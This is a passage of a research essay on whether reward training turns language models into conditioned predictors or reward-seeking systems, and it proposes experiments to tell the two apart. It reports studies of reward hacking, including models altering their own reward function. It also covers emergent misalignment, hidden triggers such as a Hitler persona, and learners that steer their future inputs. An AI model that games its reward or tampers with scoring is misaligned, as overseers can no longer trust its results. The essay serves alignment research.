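| None | 1.17 | 0.41 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 0.50 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
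| RLOO | 1.28 | 0.51 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| Adjusted rewards, forward penalty | 1.60 | 0.57 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

After GRPO, the answers varied more in wording but less in meaning. The number of distinct kinds of answer was practically unchanged, given a standard error of about 0.25. Someone who reported only one of these measures could claim that reinforcement learning increases variety, reduces it or has no effect on it, depending on the measure.

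People can easily blame the wrong training method for a model's behaviour. In 2022, the pseudonymous researcher Janus described how OpenAI's text-davinci-002 gave almost the same answer every time to questions that have many reasonable answers. Asked for a random number between 0 and 100, it strongly favoured 97. The essay, *Mysteries of mode collapse*, mistakenly attributed this to RLHF. OpenAI later disclosed that it had trained the model with FeedME, which is supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations and on model outputs that labellers had given the top rating.

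The correction rules out the policy gradient, the reward model and negative weighting as causes in that case, but not selection by human ratings. FeedME is close to filtered imitation, and Hubinger and colleagues expected it to have about the same effect as a direct reinforcement learning update. If labellers consistently give top marks to one careful style of answer, conditioning on top marks will favour that style. The narrow outputs of text-davinci-002 could therefore come from a conditioned predictor, and we can't identify the training method from narrowness alone. Training on rewards doesn't always narrow outputs either, since runs that only penalised failures kept most of the base model's variety.

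### Many attempts at the same problem

Pass@k combines variety with correctness, and it allows a sharper test. If a base model solves a training problem with probability p, the penalised optimum solves it with probability

p e^(1/β) / (1 − p + p e^(1/β)),

which is greater than p for every p between 0 and 1. At β = 0.5, a success rate of 1% becomes 7%. An optimally conditioned model would therefore beat the base model on every training problem for any number of attempts.

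On test problems, reward-trained models often don't solve anything their base models couldn't solve with enough attempts. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue and colleagues (2025) drew up to hundreds of answers per problem from base models and their RLVR-trained versions. The trained models did better with one attempt, but as the number of attempts grew, the base models caught up and then solved more problems. Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR makes a model more reliable at finding solutions it could already produce, but doesn't add new ones. The GRPO runs on MATH and CodeContests described earlier show the same pattern on a smaller scale.

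A crossing of this kind can happen when training makes the model better at some problems and worse at others. Suppose training raises the success rate on one test problem from 50% to 90% and lowers it on another from 5% to 0.1%. Average accuracy on a single attempt rises from 27.5% to 45%. With 256 attempts at each problem, the base model will almost certainly solve both, while the trained model has a 23% chance of solving the second. The trained model may have lost a rare method that the second problem needed, because that method seldom helped on the training problems.

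The result is therefore evidence against the claim that reward training conditions the base model on success for each problem separately. It is weaker evidence against conditioning on something more general, such as "this is how high-scoring solutions usually look", because that could easily make an unusual method rarer. *The Choice of Divergence* reports that pass@k declined with the usual penalty and with no penalty, while a forward penalty improved both pass@1 and pass@k, so at least part of the crossing depends on the training recipe.

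Three replies to Yue and colleagues dispute different parts of their argument. In *ProRL*, Liu and colleagues (2025) suspected that the reward training had been too short and too narrow. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science questions, logic puzzles and instructions. The trained model solved some tasks that the starting model failed on every attempt. The gains were largest where the starting model was weakest, and on some mathematics problems the pattern that Yue and colleagues reported remained. But the starting model had already been trained on another model's reasoning, so it wasn't a base model. The runs also kept a KL penalty but periodically replaced the reference with a recent version of the policy, so the penalty didn't keep the model close to where it began. If each stage reached its optimum, n stages would multiply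 the original probabilities by exp(nR/β), the same as a single stage with a penalty n times weaker.

Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, objected to the scoring. A response counts as correct if its final answer is right, even if the reasoning is nonsense, so a model given hundreds of attempts can get credit for lucky guesses. Answers on the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one 23% of the time. When Wen and colleagues also required correct reasoning, the trained model stayed ahead of the base model on AIME problems at every number of attempts. Another language model judged the reasoning, so the result depends on that judge not favouring either model's style. Yue and colleagues had anticipated the problem. They checked some of the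 base models' rare successes by hand and found valid reasoning for most of the problems they examined.

To avoid uncertainty about what a base model already knows, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, made up functions that transform strings of letters. They first taught a model each function separately. Reinforcement learning on problems that combined two functions then enabled the model to solve problems that combined more than two. Reinforcement learning on single functions didn't have this effect, and neither did filtered imitation on the same two-function problems. This is good evidence that reward training can teach a general way of combining skills. It leaves open whether the combination was absent before or only extremely improbable. That difference hardly matters for the formula, because a reward between 0 and 1 can multiply the odds of success by up to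 exp(1/β), which is 7.4 at β = 0.5 and about 10⁴³ at β = 0.01. With a weak enough penalty, a distribution that is formally the base model conditioned on evidence can solve problems that the base model would never have solved in practice.

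## Tests that could tell a conditioned predictor from a reward-shaped system

Suppose that reward training leaves a policy that writes A1 90% of the time and B1 10% of the time. Conditioning the base model on success would give 69% and 31%, but this mismatch does not rule out the conditioning hypothesis, because the policy is exactly the base model conditioned on acceptance by a hypothetical reviewer. This reviewer accepts every A1, about a quarter of the B1s and none of the wrong answers. Out of 1,000 base model responses, the reviewer would accept 400 copies of A1 and about 44 of B1, which is 90% and 10%.

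Conditioning the base model on a reviewer's acceptance can reproduce any policy whose responses all have some probability under the base model. The reviewer accepts response y with probability P(y)/P₀(y), divided by the largest value of this ratio, where P(y) is the response's probability under the policy and P₀(y) is its probability under the base model. Researchers therefore can't determine from responses alone, however many they collect, whether the model is a conditioned predictor.

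A useful test needs predictions made before training starts. Supporters of the conditioning view have to predict the trained model's behavior from the base model and a stated condition. Their opponents have to predict what the model will do when a worse response scores higher than a better one.

### What reward reinforces and what a model seeks

Reward training reinforces whatever computation led to high scores, but a reward-shaped system needn't aim at a high score. The alignment researcher Alex Turner made this argument in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He defined a reward optimiser as an agent that gets a lot of reward and, when it can have either the reward or the completed task but not both, reliably chooses the reward. He argued that policy gradient methods such as PPO probably won't produce one.

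In one of his examples, a person trains an AI to put rubbish in a bin by pressing a button whenever it succeeds. At each press, the network is processing the rubbish and the bin, so the update strengthens those computations. The AI may later learn that the button changes its weights, but by then training has reinforced its decisions about rubbish and not any decision to press the button. If the AI pressed the button itself, the update would also make it put away less rubbish, which gives it a reason not to.

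Developers who select for high reward won't necessarily get a system that pursues it. Turner made this point by comparison with evolution, which selected for reproductive fitness without producing animals that pursue fitness as such. Selecting for reward also selects for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours reaching red objects as strongly as reaching the goal. In the A/B example, giving the right answer, writing the token 1 and satisfying the checker all earn the same reward, so the reward can't determine which of them the model pursues.

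The pseudonymous writer Gwern objected that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Another reader, in *When is reward ever the optimization target*, asked for proofs or experiments that would settle the matter. Some theorems guarantee convergence to the policy with the highest reward, but Turner pointed out that their conditions don't hold for real agents. A person who learned by an algorithm that met those conditions would try every drug in the world. Part of the dispute is about words. A training algorithm searches for a policy that scores well, but that policy may or may not search for high scores itself when it runs.

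Turner's essay left open how pretraining would affect its argument. Pretraining includes text about rewards and scoring, so a language model's reasoning can refer to them from the first step of reward training, which can then reinforce that reasoning. Turner has since dropped his argument that early training would have no reward-focused thinking to reinforce. He now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, but he still predicts that it won't arise spontaneously from ordinary reinforcement learning.

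A model that is not a conditioned predictor could therefore be pursuing either reward or something that was correlated with reward in training. Several of the tests below can provide evidence against conditioning without distinguishing between these two possibilities.

### Whether equally rewarded responses keep their ratio

The most direct test of conditioning uses responses with equal rewards. Researchers choose prompts that have at least two correct methods and count how often the model uses each before and after training. If training conditions the base model on success, the odds between the methods shouldn't change. For A1 against B1, they should stay at 0.40 to 0.18, or 2.2 to 1. Across many prompts, a plot of the log odds after training against the log odds before should follow a line with a slope of 1. A steeper slope would mean that common methods had gained just because they were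 common.

The wrong answers provide a second check if the model still makes enough mistakes. The base model writes A2 twenty times as often as B2. At a penalised optimum, both would be rarer, but the ratio would be the same.

The closest existing experiment produced evidence against conditioning. GX-Chen and colleagues gave a model the same reward for writing either of two numbers, and nearly every run settled on one of them.

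A constant ratio would be weaker evidence than a drifting one, because reward training can also leave the ratio almost unchanged. If the four responses are one choice with four logits, unpenalised training gives A1 81% of the correct responses by the time the success rate reaches 91%. In the original version, with one choice for the opening and another for the answer, the exact policy gradient gives A1 only 71% at the same success rate. This is close to the 69% that conditioning predicts, but only because two effects nearly cancel at these starting probabilities. The updates make B more common because it leads to more correct answers, but they also improve the answers after A faster because most samples pass through A. Later in training the effects stop cancelling and A1's share rises again, so researchers should measure the ratio at several success rates.

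Small differences in reward can also ruin the test. A length penalty or a bonus for tidy formatting might favour one method, and when the KL penalty is weak, even a tiny difference in reward produces a large shift towards that method. Researchers also need a reliable way to tell which method a long solution uses, and they have to sample from the model's unaltered probabilities.

### The same responses with different signs

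Researchers could also test whether it matters if a model learns from successes or from failures. With right-or-wrong rewards, both give the same expected update on fresh samples, so the test needs a fixed set of responses. Researchers could draw 1,000 responses from the base model once, train one copy on the correct ones, train a second to avoid the wrong ones, and train a third both ways. They would then compare the copies on unrelated tasks.

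In the A/B example, the copies already differ on the training prompt. The copy that trains on the 580 correct responses ends up beginning with A 69% of the time. The second copy trains by penalising the 420 wrong responses, 400 of which begin with A. The average push on A's logit is a − 0.95, where a is the current probability of A. This push starts at −0.15 and gets stronger as A becomes rarer, until the copy always begins with B. Both copies learn to answer 1 every time, so they have the same accuracy even though they begin their responses differently. The copy that trains on both sets of responses, with weights of +0.42 and −0.58, also stops beginning with A.

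If these copies then behaved differently on new tasks, the reason might only be how far each had moved from the base model, or which responses it had stopped writing. The difference alone would not show that penalties had taught the model a different goal. A fair comparison would use copies with the same success rate and nearly the same probabilities on the training prompts. If those copies still behaved differently on new tasks, "the base model conditioned on success" could describe at most one of them.

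The runs by Zhu, Xia and colleagues and by Tang and colleagues don't settle this question. Both groups sampled new responses during training, so the runs soon differed in their samples as well as their signs. Both groups also tested mainly on mathematics.

### A copy with a different history

Two models can write the same text for different reasons. To look for such a difference, researchers could have a reward-trained model write many responses, then train a fresh copy of its base model to predict them using only the next-token loss, with no reward. Once the two models were hard to tell apart on ordinary prompts, the researchers would compare them on unfamiliar prompts and examine their internal states.

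A participant in an online debate about RLHF described a case in which a model's training history should matter. One model is rewarded according to a probe that reads its internal state and estimates whether it is being truthful. A second model learns to copy the first only from the text it produces. Even if both models wrote exactly the same things, the participant expected the first to score higher on the probe, because training had adjusted its internal state to raise that score. More generally, the participant claimed that next-token loss corrects any bias in a predictor's output and so doesn't favor internal computation that misleads an observer, whereas reward training might.

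A researcher who had worked on RLHF at OpenAI suspected that it was magical thinking to say one model "fights" its developers while the other merely simulates a fighter, since both would take actions with the same expected effects. We know that next-token training optimises log loss and reward training optimises an estimate of reward, but we don't know what either finished model is optimising.

The experiment could at least test whether the difference affects behaviour. One useful prompt would include an unfamiliar scoring rule. A model that predicts what will score well should adapt to the new rule, while a copy that has learned only the old style of answer should keep using it. If the two behaved alike on many such prompts, the training method would seem to matter less than the text it produced.

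Agreement between the copy and the original model would still be hard to interpret. If the original chooses its words by computing what will score well, the most accurate predictor of those words has to compute this too, just as predicting a number's prime factors requires factorising it. The copy might therefore learn the same mechanism through imitation. Disagreement could also have other causes, since no copy is exact and a rare response may be missing from its training data. If reward training has led the original to reason in a private code, the copy might reproduce the code without using it. Researchers would need to know how much two copies differ when trained on the same responses with different random seeds, and how much two models differ when trained with the same reward.

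Developers already train smaller models on the outputs of reward-trained ones, but comparing the two would mix the effect of training history with the effects of model size and data.

### Choosing tokens for their later effects

Pretraining is consequence-blind because its text is fixed, so a model that picks its outputs for their later effects must have learned to do so some other way. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, designed two small tests for this behavior. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that a learner causes in its own future inputs, as when a news recommender makes its users easier to predict. The incentive to cause such a change is hidden if the learner doesn't act on it.

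In the supervised test, a system predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so its best prediction for each is zero. If it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, however, the other stops varying on the next round and becomes easy to predict. In the reinforcement learning test, the system plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own past choices:

| Previous choice | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
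|---|---|---|
| Defect | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperate | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the reward in the current round by 0.5 and raises the reward in the next round by 1. The learning algorithm uses only the current reward, so a learner that ignores later effects should defect.

Ordinary gradient descent and policy gradient passed the test almost every time. Failures became common when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Learners that happened to invest in the next round did better and got copied, although nobody had changed the loss or the reward. Larger populations and more frequent replacement made failure more likely.

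A form of Q-learning failed without any such selection, cooperating 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. It usually repeated its choice from the previous round, so when it cooperated, it usually also received the benefit of having cooperated the round before. It treated this correlation as an effect of the current choice, and so overestimated the current-round reward for cooperating.

These failures matter for language models because developers select among models as well as training them. If a company trains several versions and keeps the one whose users return most often, that selection could favour a model that changes its users. In a simulated news recommender, population-based training improved accuracy faster and also changed users' interests more. Moving the learners between environments, so that none benefited from its own earlier choices, largely removed the effect from the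 two small tests but not from the recommender.

Krueger and colleagues tested learning algorithms, and it isn't obvious how to give the same test to a trained language model. In November 2023, one of the test's designers suggested explaining the game in a prompt or, preferably, fine-tuning the model on the game and rewarding it only for the current round. The designer would consider continued cooperation after this fine-tuning fairly strong evidence that the model was dangerous. A reader objected that the model might be imitating people, who do plan ahead. Setting the game in an invented language might reduce the imitation, but a capable model could also recognise the game from the published paper. The discussion reported no results.

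Two other researchers tried something closer to ordinary text generation in late 2022. They gave models more than 1,000 prompts, each with two options labelled A and B, and asked the model to choose each with equal probability. One option contained something toxic or false. The researchers compared the probabilities that a model gave to the labels, which are themselves harmless. The original GPT-3 models were close to even, but three of four InstructGPT models gave less probability to the label of the toxic or false option. The prompts combined only about 32 pairs of options with 25 templates, so they provide less independent evidence than their number suggests.

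At first, the researchers thought the models were anticipating what they would have to write after the label. They later realised that a model could have learned to avoid any label that appears next to toxic text, without anticipating anything. OpenAI had also trained most of these models with FeedME, so their steering didn't require a policy gradient.

The researchers planned a follow-up with two kinds of prompt. The first would imply that the model should repeat the whole option after choosing a label, and the second would ask for the label alone. They expected a model that looks ahead to steer more with the first kind, but a conditioned predictor would too. Suppose the base model chooses each label half the time. After choosing the toxic option's label, it writes the toxic text 90% of the time with the first kind of prompt and 5% with the second. Conditioned on writing nothing toxic, it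 would choose that label 9% of the time with the first kind and 49% with the second.

A critic made a similar point without the numbers. A base model steers this way if its prompt says that the AI never says anything offensive, so it seemed odd to the critic to call the behaviour myopic in the base model and non-myopic after reward training. Evidence against conditioning would therefore have to come from how much the model steers. Researchers could sample the base model's continuations, calculate how much a stated condition should change the first token, and look for a larger change in the reward-trained model.

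Researchers could also test whether a model gives a lower-rated response in one conversation so that a response in another gets a higher rating. Conditioning on "this response is rated well" gives the model no reason to make that trade, and rewarding each response doesn't directly reinforce it either. A model that reliably made the trade would probably have acquired a longer-term aim or gone through a selection step like the one in population-based training.

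### Errors in the score

Flawed rewards offer a more practical test because a response can score well without being good. Suppose a bug makes the checker in the A/B example also accept responses that end in 3, which isn't an answer, and the base model writes A3 once in 1,000 attempts. Conditioning on a correct answer removes A3, but conditioning on passing the check leaves it in about 0.17% of responses. If the bug also gives A3 a reward of 1.1 instead of 1, the optimal policy under the penalised objective at β = 0.01 writes A3 97% of the time.

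All three results come from conditioning the same base model, so a model that exploits a bug could still be a conditioned predictor. The exploit rules out only the reassuring version of that hypothesis, in which training selects for good work. Researchers can test this version by asking the base model for careful, honest solutions, or by filtering its samples for them, and then measuring how often it exploits the bug. If this version is right, the trained model should exploit the bug no more often than the base model does under those conditions. The comparison is complicated because reward training also makes models more skilful, so the trained model may find bugs that its base model couldn't. The exploit may also be too rare in the base model to measure.

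People call two different behaviours "reward hacking", and Turner has urged researchers to separate them. In specification gaming, the model finds an unintended way to satisfy a test. In reward optimisation, it tries to raise the score for its own sake, for example by altering the program that calculates it. Turner says that almost everything observed so far is specification gaming, which his 2022 essay didn't rule out. In an Anthropic experiment that led Claude through increasingly blatant forms of gaming, the model altered its own reward function in far fewer than 1% of about 33,000 trials. This fits his prediction, though a model might leave its reward function alone for many reasons.

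Reading a model's reasoning doesn't settle its motive. A model that writes that it wants a higher reward may be using "reward" as shorthand for doing well, repeating how people write about AI systems, treating reward as a means to something else, or valuing reward itself. Turner instead proposes a test in which the model repeatedly chooses between leaving a task unfinished for a higher reward and finishing it for no gain in reward. To prove him wrong, the model would have to prefer the reward more than 70% of the time in varied settings, and it would have to tamper with the reward signal or deceive whoever assigns the reward. The preference would also have to come from standard reinforcement learning, without instructions or demonstrations that taught it.

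### The same behaviour under a changed prompt

Researchers have found that a model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of misbehaviour, such as writing insecure code without being asked, can start behaving badly in unrelated conversations, which they call emergent misalignment. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) cites recent evidence that reward hacking generalises in a similar way.

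In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied emergent misalignment in the company's production reinforcement learning. They found that changing the training prompt substantially reduced it, according to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026). The technique, called inoculation prompting, presents the unwanted behaviour as acceptable during training, for example by stating that reward hacking is allowed on coding tasks. The model can still hack and receives the same reward for it, but it learns less misbehaviour elsewhere.

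Supporters of conditioning can explain this with Bayes' rule. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model starts with a 1% probability that the Assistant is malicious. A malicious assistant would write insecure code unasked half the time, and a well-meaning one 1% of the time. One example of unrequested insecure code raises the probability of malice to 34%. If the prompt asks for insecure code, a malicious assistant might write it 90% of the time and a well-meaning one 80%, so the same example raises the probability only to 1.1%, because the request mostly accounts for the code.

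Marks and colleagues make this reasoning more definite with their persona selection model, the view that post-training refines one simulated character. On this view, each rewarded response is evidence about what sort of character the Assistant is. Rewarded hacking suggests a cheat if it goes against the user's wishes, but someone who follows instructions if the user permitted it.

People who think reward reshapes the system can also cite this result as evidence. Without the changed prompt, rewarding one narrow exploit altered behaviour far outside the task, and a base model conditioned on good work wouldn't behave that way. They can also explain the prompt's effect without mentioning character. If a model hacks 2% of the time, training has to raise its logit for hacking by 8.5 to bring the rate to 99%. If the prompt has already raised the rate to 80%, the logit only has to rise by another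 3.2. A smaller change to the weights should have smaller side effects, whatever those weights represent.

In *Inoculation Prompting: Instructing LLMs to misbehave at train-time improves test-time alignment*, Wichers and colleagues (2025) used supervised learning to train models on responses with two traits, such as playfulness and brevity. When the training prompts asked for brevity, the models became almost as playful as after ordinary training but learned almost no brevity. In general, as both explanations predict, the more a prompt brought out a trait in the original model, the less of that trait the model showed later under neutral prompts, though there were exceptions.

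Neither account predicts that inoculation removes the behaviour, and it often doesn't. Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting: Eliciting traits from LLMs during training can suppress them at test-time*, trained models on insecure code with a prompt that called the assistant malicious and evil. The models behaved well with no system prompt but misbehaved when told "You are evil". They also misbehaved somewhat when told that they wrote insecure code, or even secure code.

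Dubiński and colleagues found that such triggers are common. In one experiment, they trained GPT-4.1 on answers that fitted Hitler's biography, mixed with thousands of ordinary examples. When later given a particular formatting instruction, the model adopted the persona and called itself Hitler in 31% of answers about its name. In most runs, training with the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" nearly eliminated this when the model was tested without a system prompt. Adding the training prompt back for the test raised the rate to nearly 100%. The persona also appeared with "When roleplaying, be funny!" and with an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters, though the results varied greatly between runs. A different training prompt worked much better, and only very similar wording brought the persona back.

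A simple version of persona selection has trouble explaining the result with the reversed instruction. A predictor that had inferred that the assistant plays strange characters when asked should be less likely to play one when told not to. The model seems to have linked the persona partly to the prompt's wording rather than its meaning. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that models learn conditional personas, which appear only with certain cues. This revision fits the data, but it makes the theory harder to refute unless its supporters can predict which cues will work.

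Dubiński and colleagues then tried to bring their experiments closer to reinforcement learning. They had GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B write confident false answers to trivia questions under a prompt that asked for them, and trained GPT-4.1 on each set with the same prompt. A model that trains on an unfiltered sample of its own outputs has almost nothing to learn, so they discarded every response that contained a word beginning with "a". The misalignment rates below come from unrelated questions:

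| Training responses | With the training prompt | With a similar, harmless prompt | With the opposite prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1's own | 11.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-32B's | 21.6% | Above 0% | Above 0% |

Training on its own responses helped GPT-4.1 considerably. It also helped DeepSeek-V3.1 in a similar experiment, but not Qwen3-32B. When Dubiński and colleagues compared five sources of data, from the model's own responses to the least familiar, misalignment under the triggers rose with the next-token loss on the training responses. The loss measures how far the weights have to move to fit the data, so this somewhat supports the explanation based on the size of the change. Adding written reasoning to the training data also reduced the misalignment but did not eliminate it.

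All these follow-ups used supervised fine-tuning, so they don't replicate the Anthropic result for reinforcement learning, but they do reveal a weakness in the usual tests for misalignment. In a further experiment, Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when insecure code made up 90% of the data, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4% of the time, compared with 25% when the prompt asked for answers formatted as a Python string. MacDiarmid and colleagues had also found context-dependent misalignment in a model after RLHF. A test of what a flawed reward has taught should therefore include prompts that resemble the training tasks.

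Changing the pretraining data would separate the explanations better than changing the prompt. Marks and colleagues recommend adding examples of admirable AI characters to that data, which should help only if post-training draws on characters learned in pretraining. As a control for his own prediction, Turner suggests repeating any apparent case of reward-seeking with a model whose training data contained nothing about AI systems, reinforcement learning or reward hacking. Researchers could pretrain two models, one with such text and one without it, and give both the same flawed reward. Persona selection predicts that the second model will learn the exploit but show less of the broader misbehaviour. If the misbehaviour spread just as widely in both, stories about misaligned AI couldn't be its source. But the second model's training data would still include text about human cheats and liars,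 and the model might infer the same kind of character from it.
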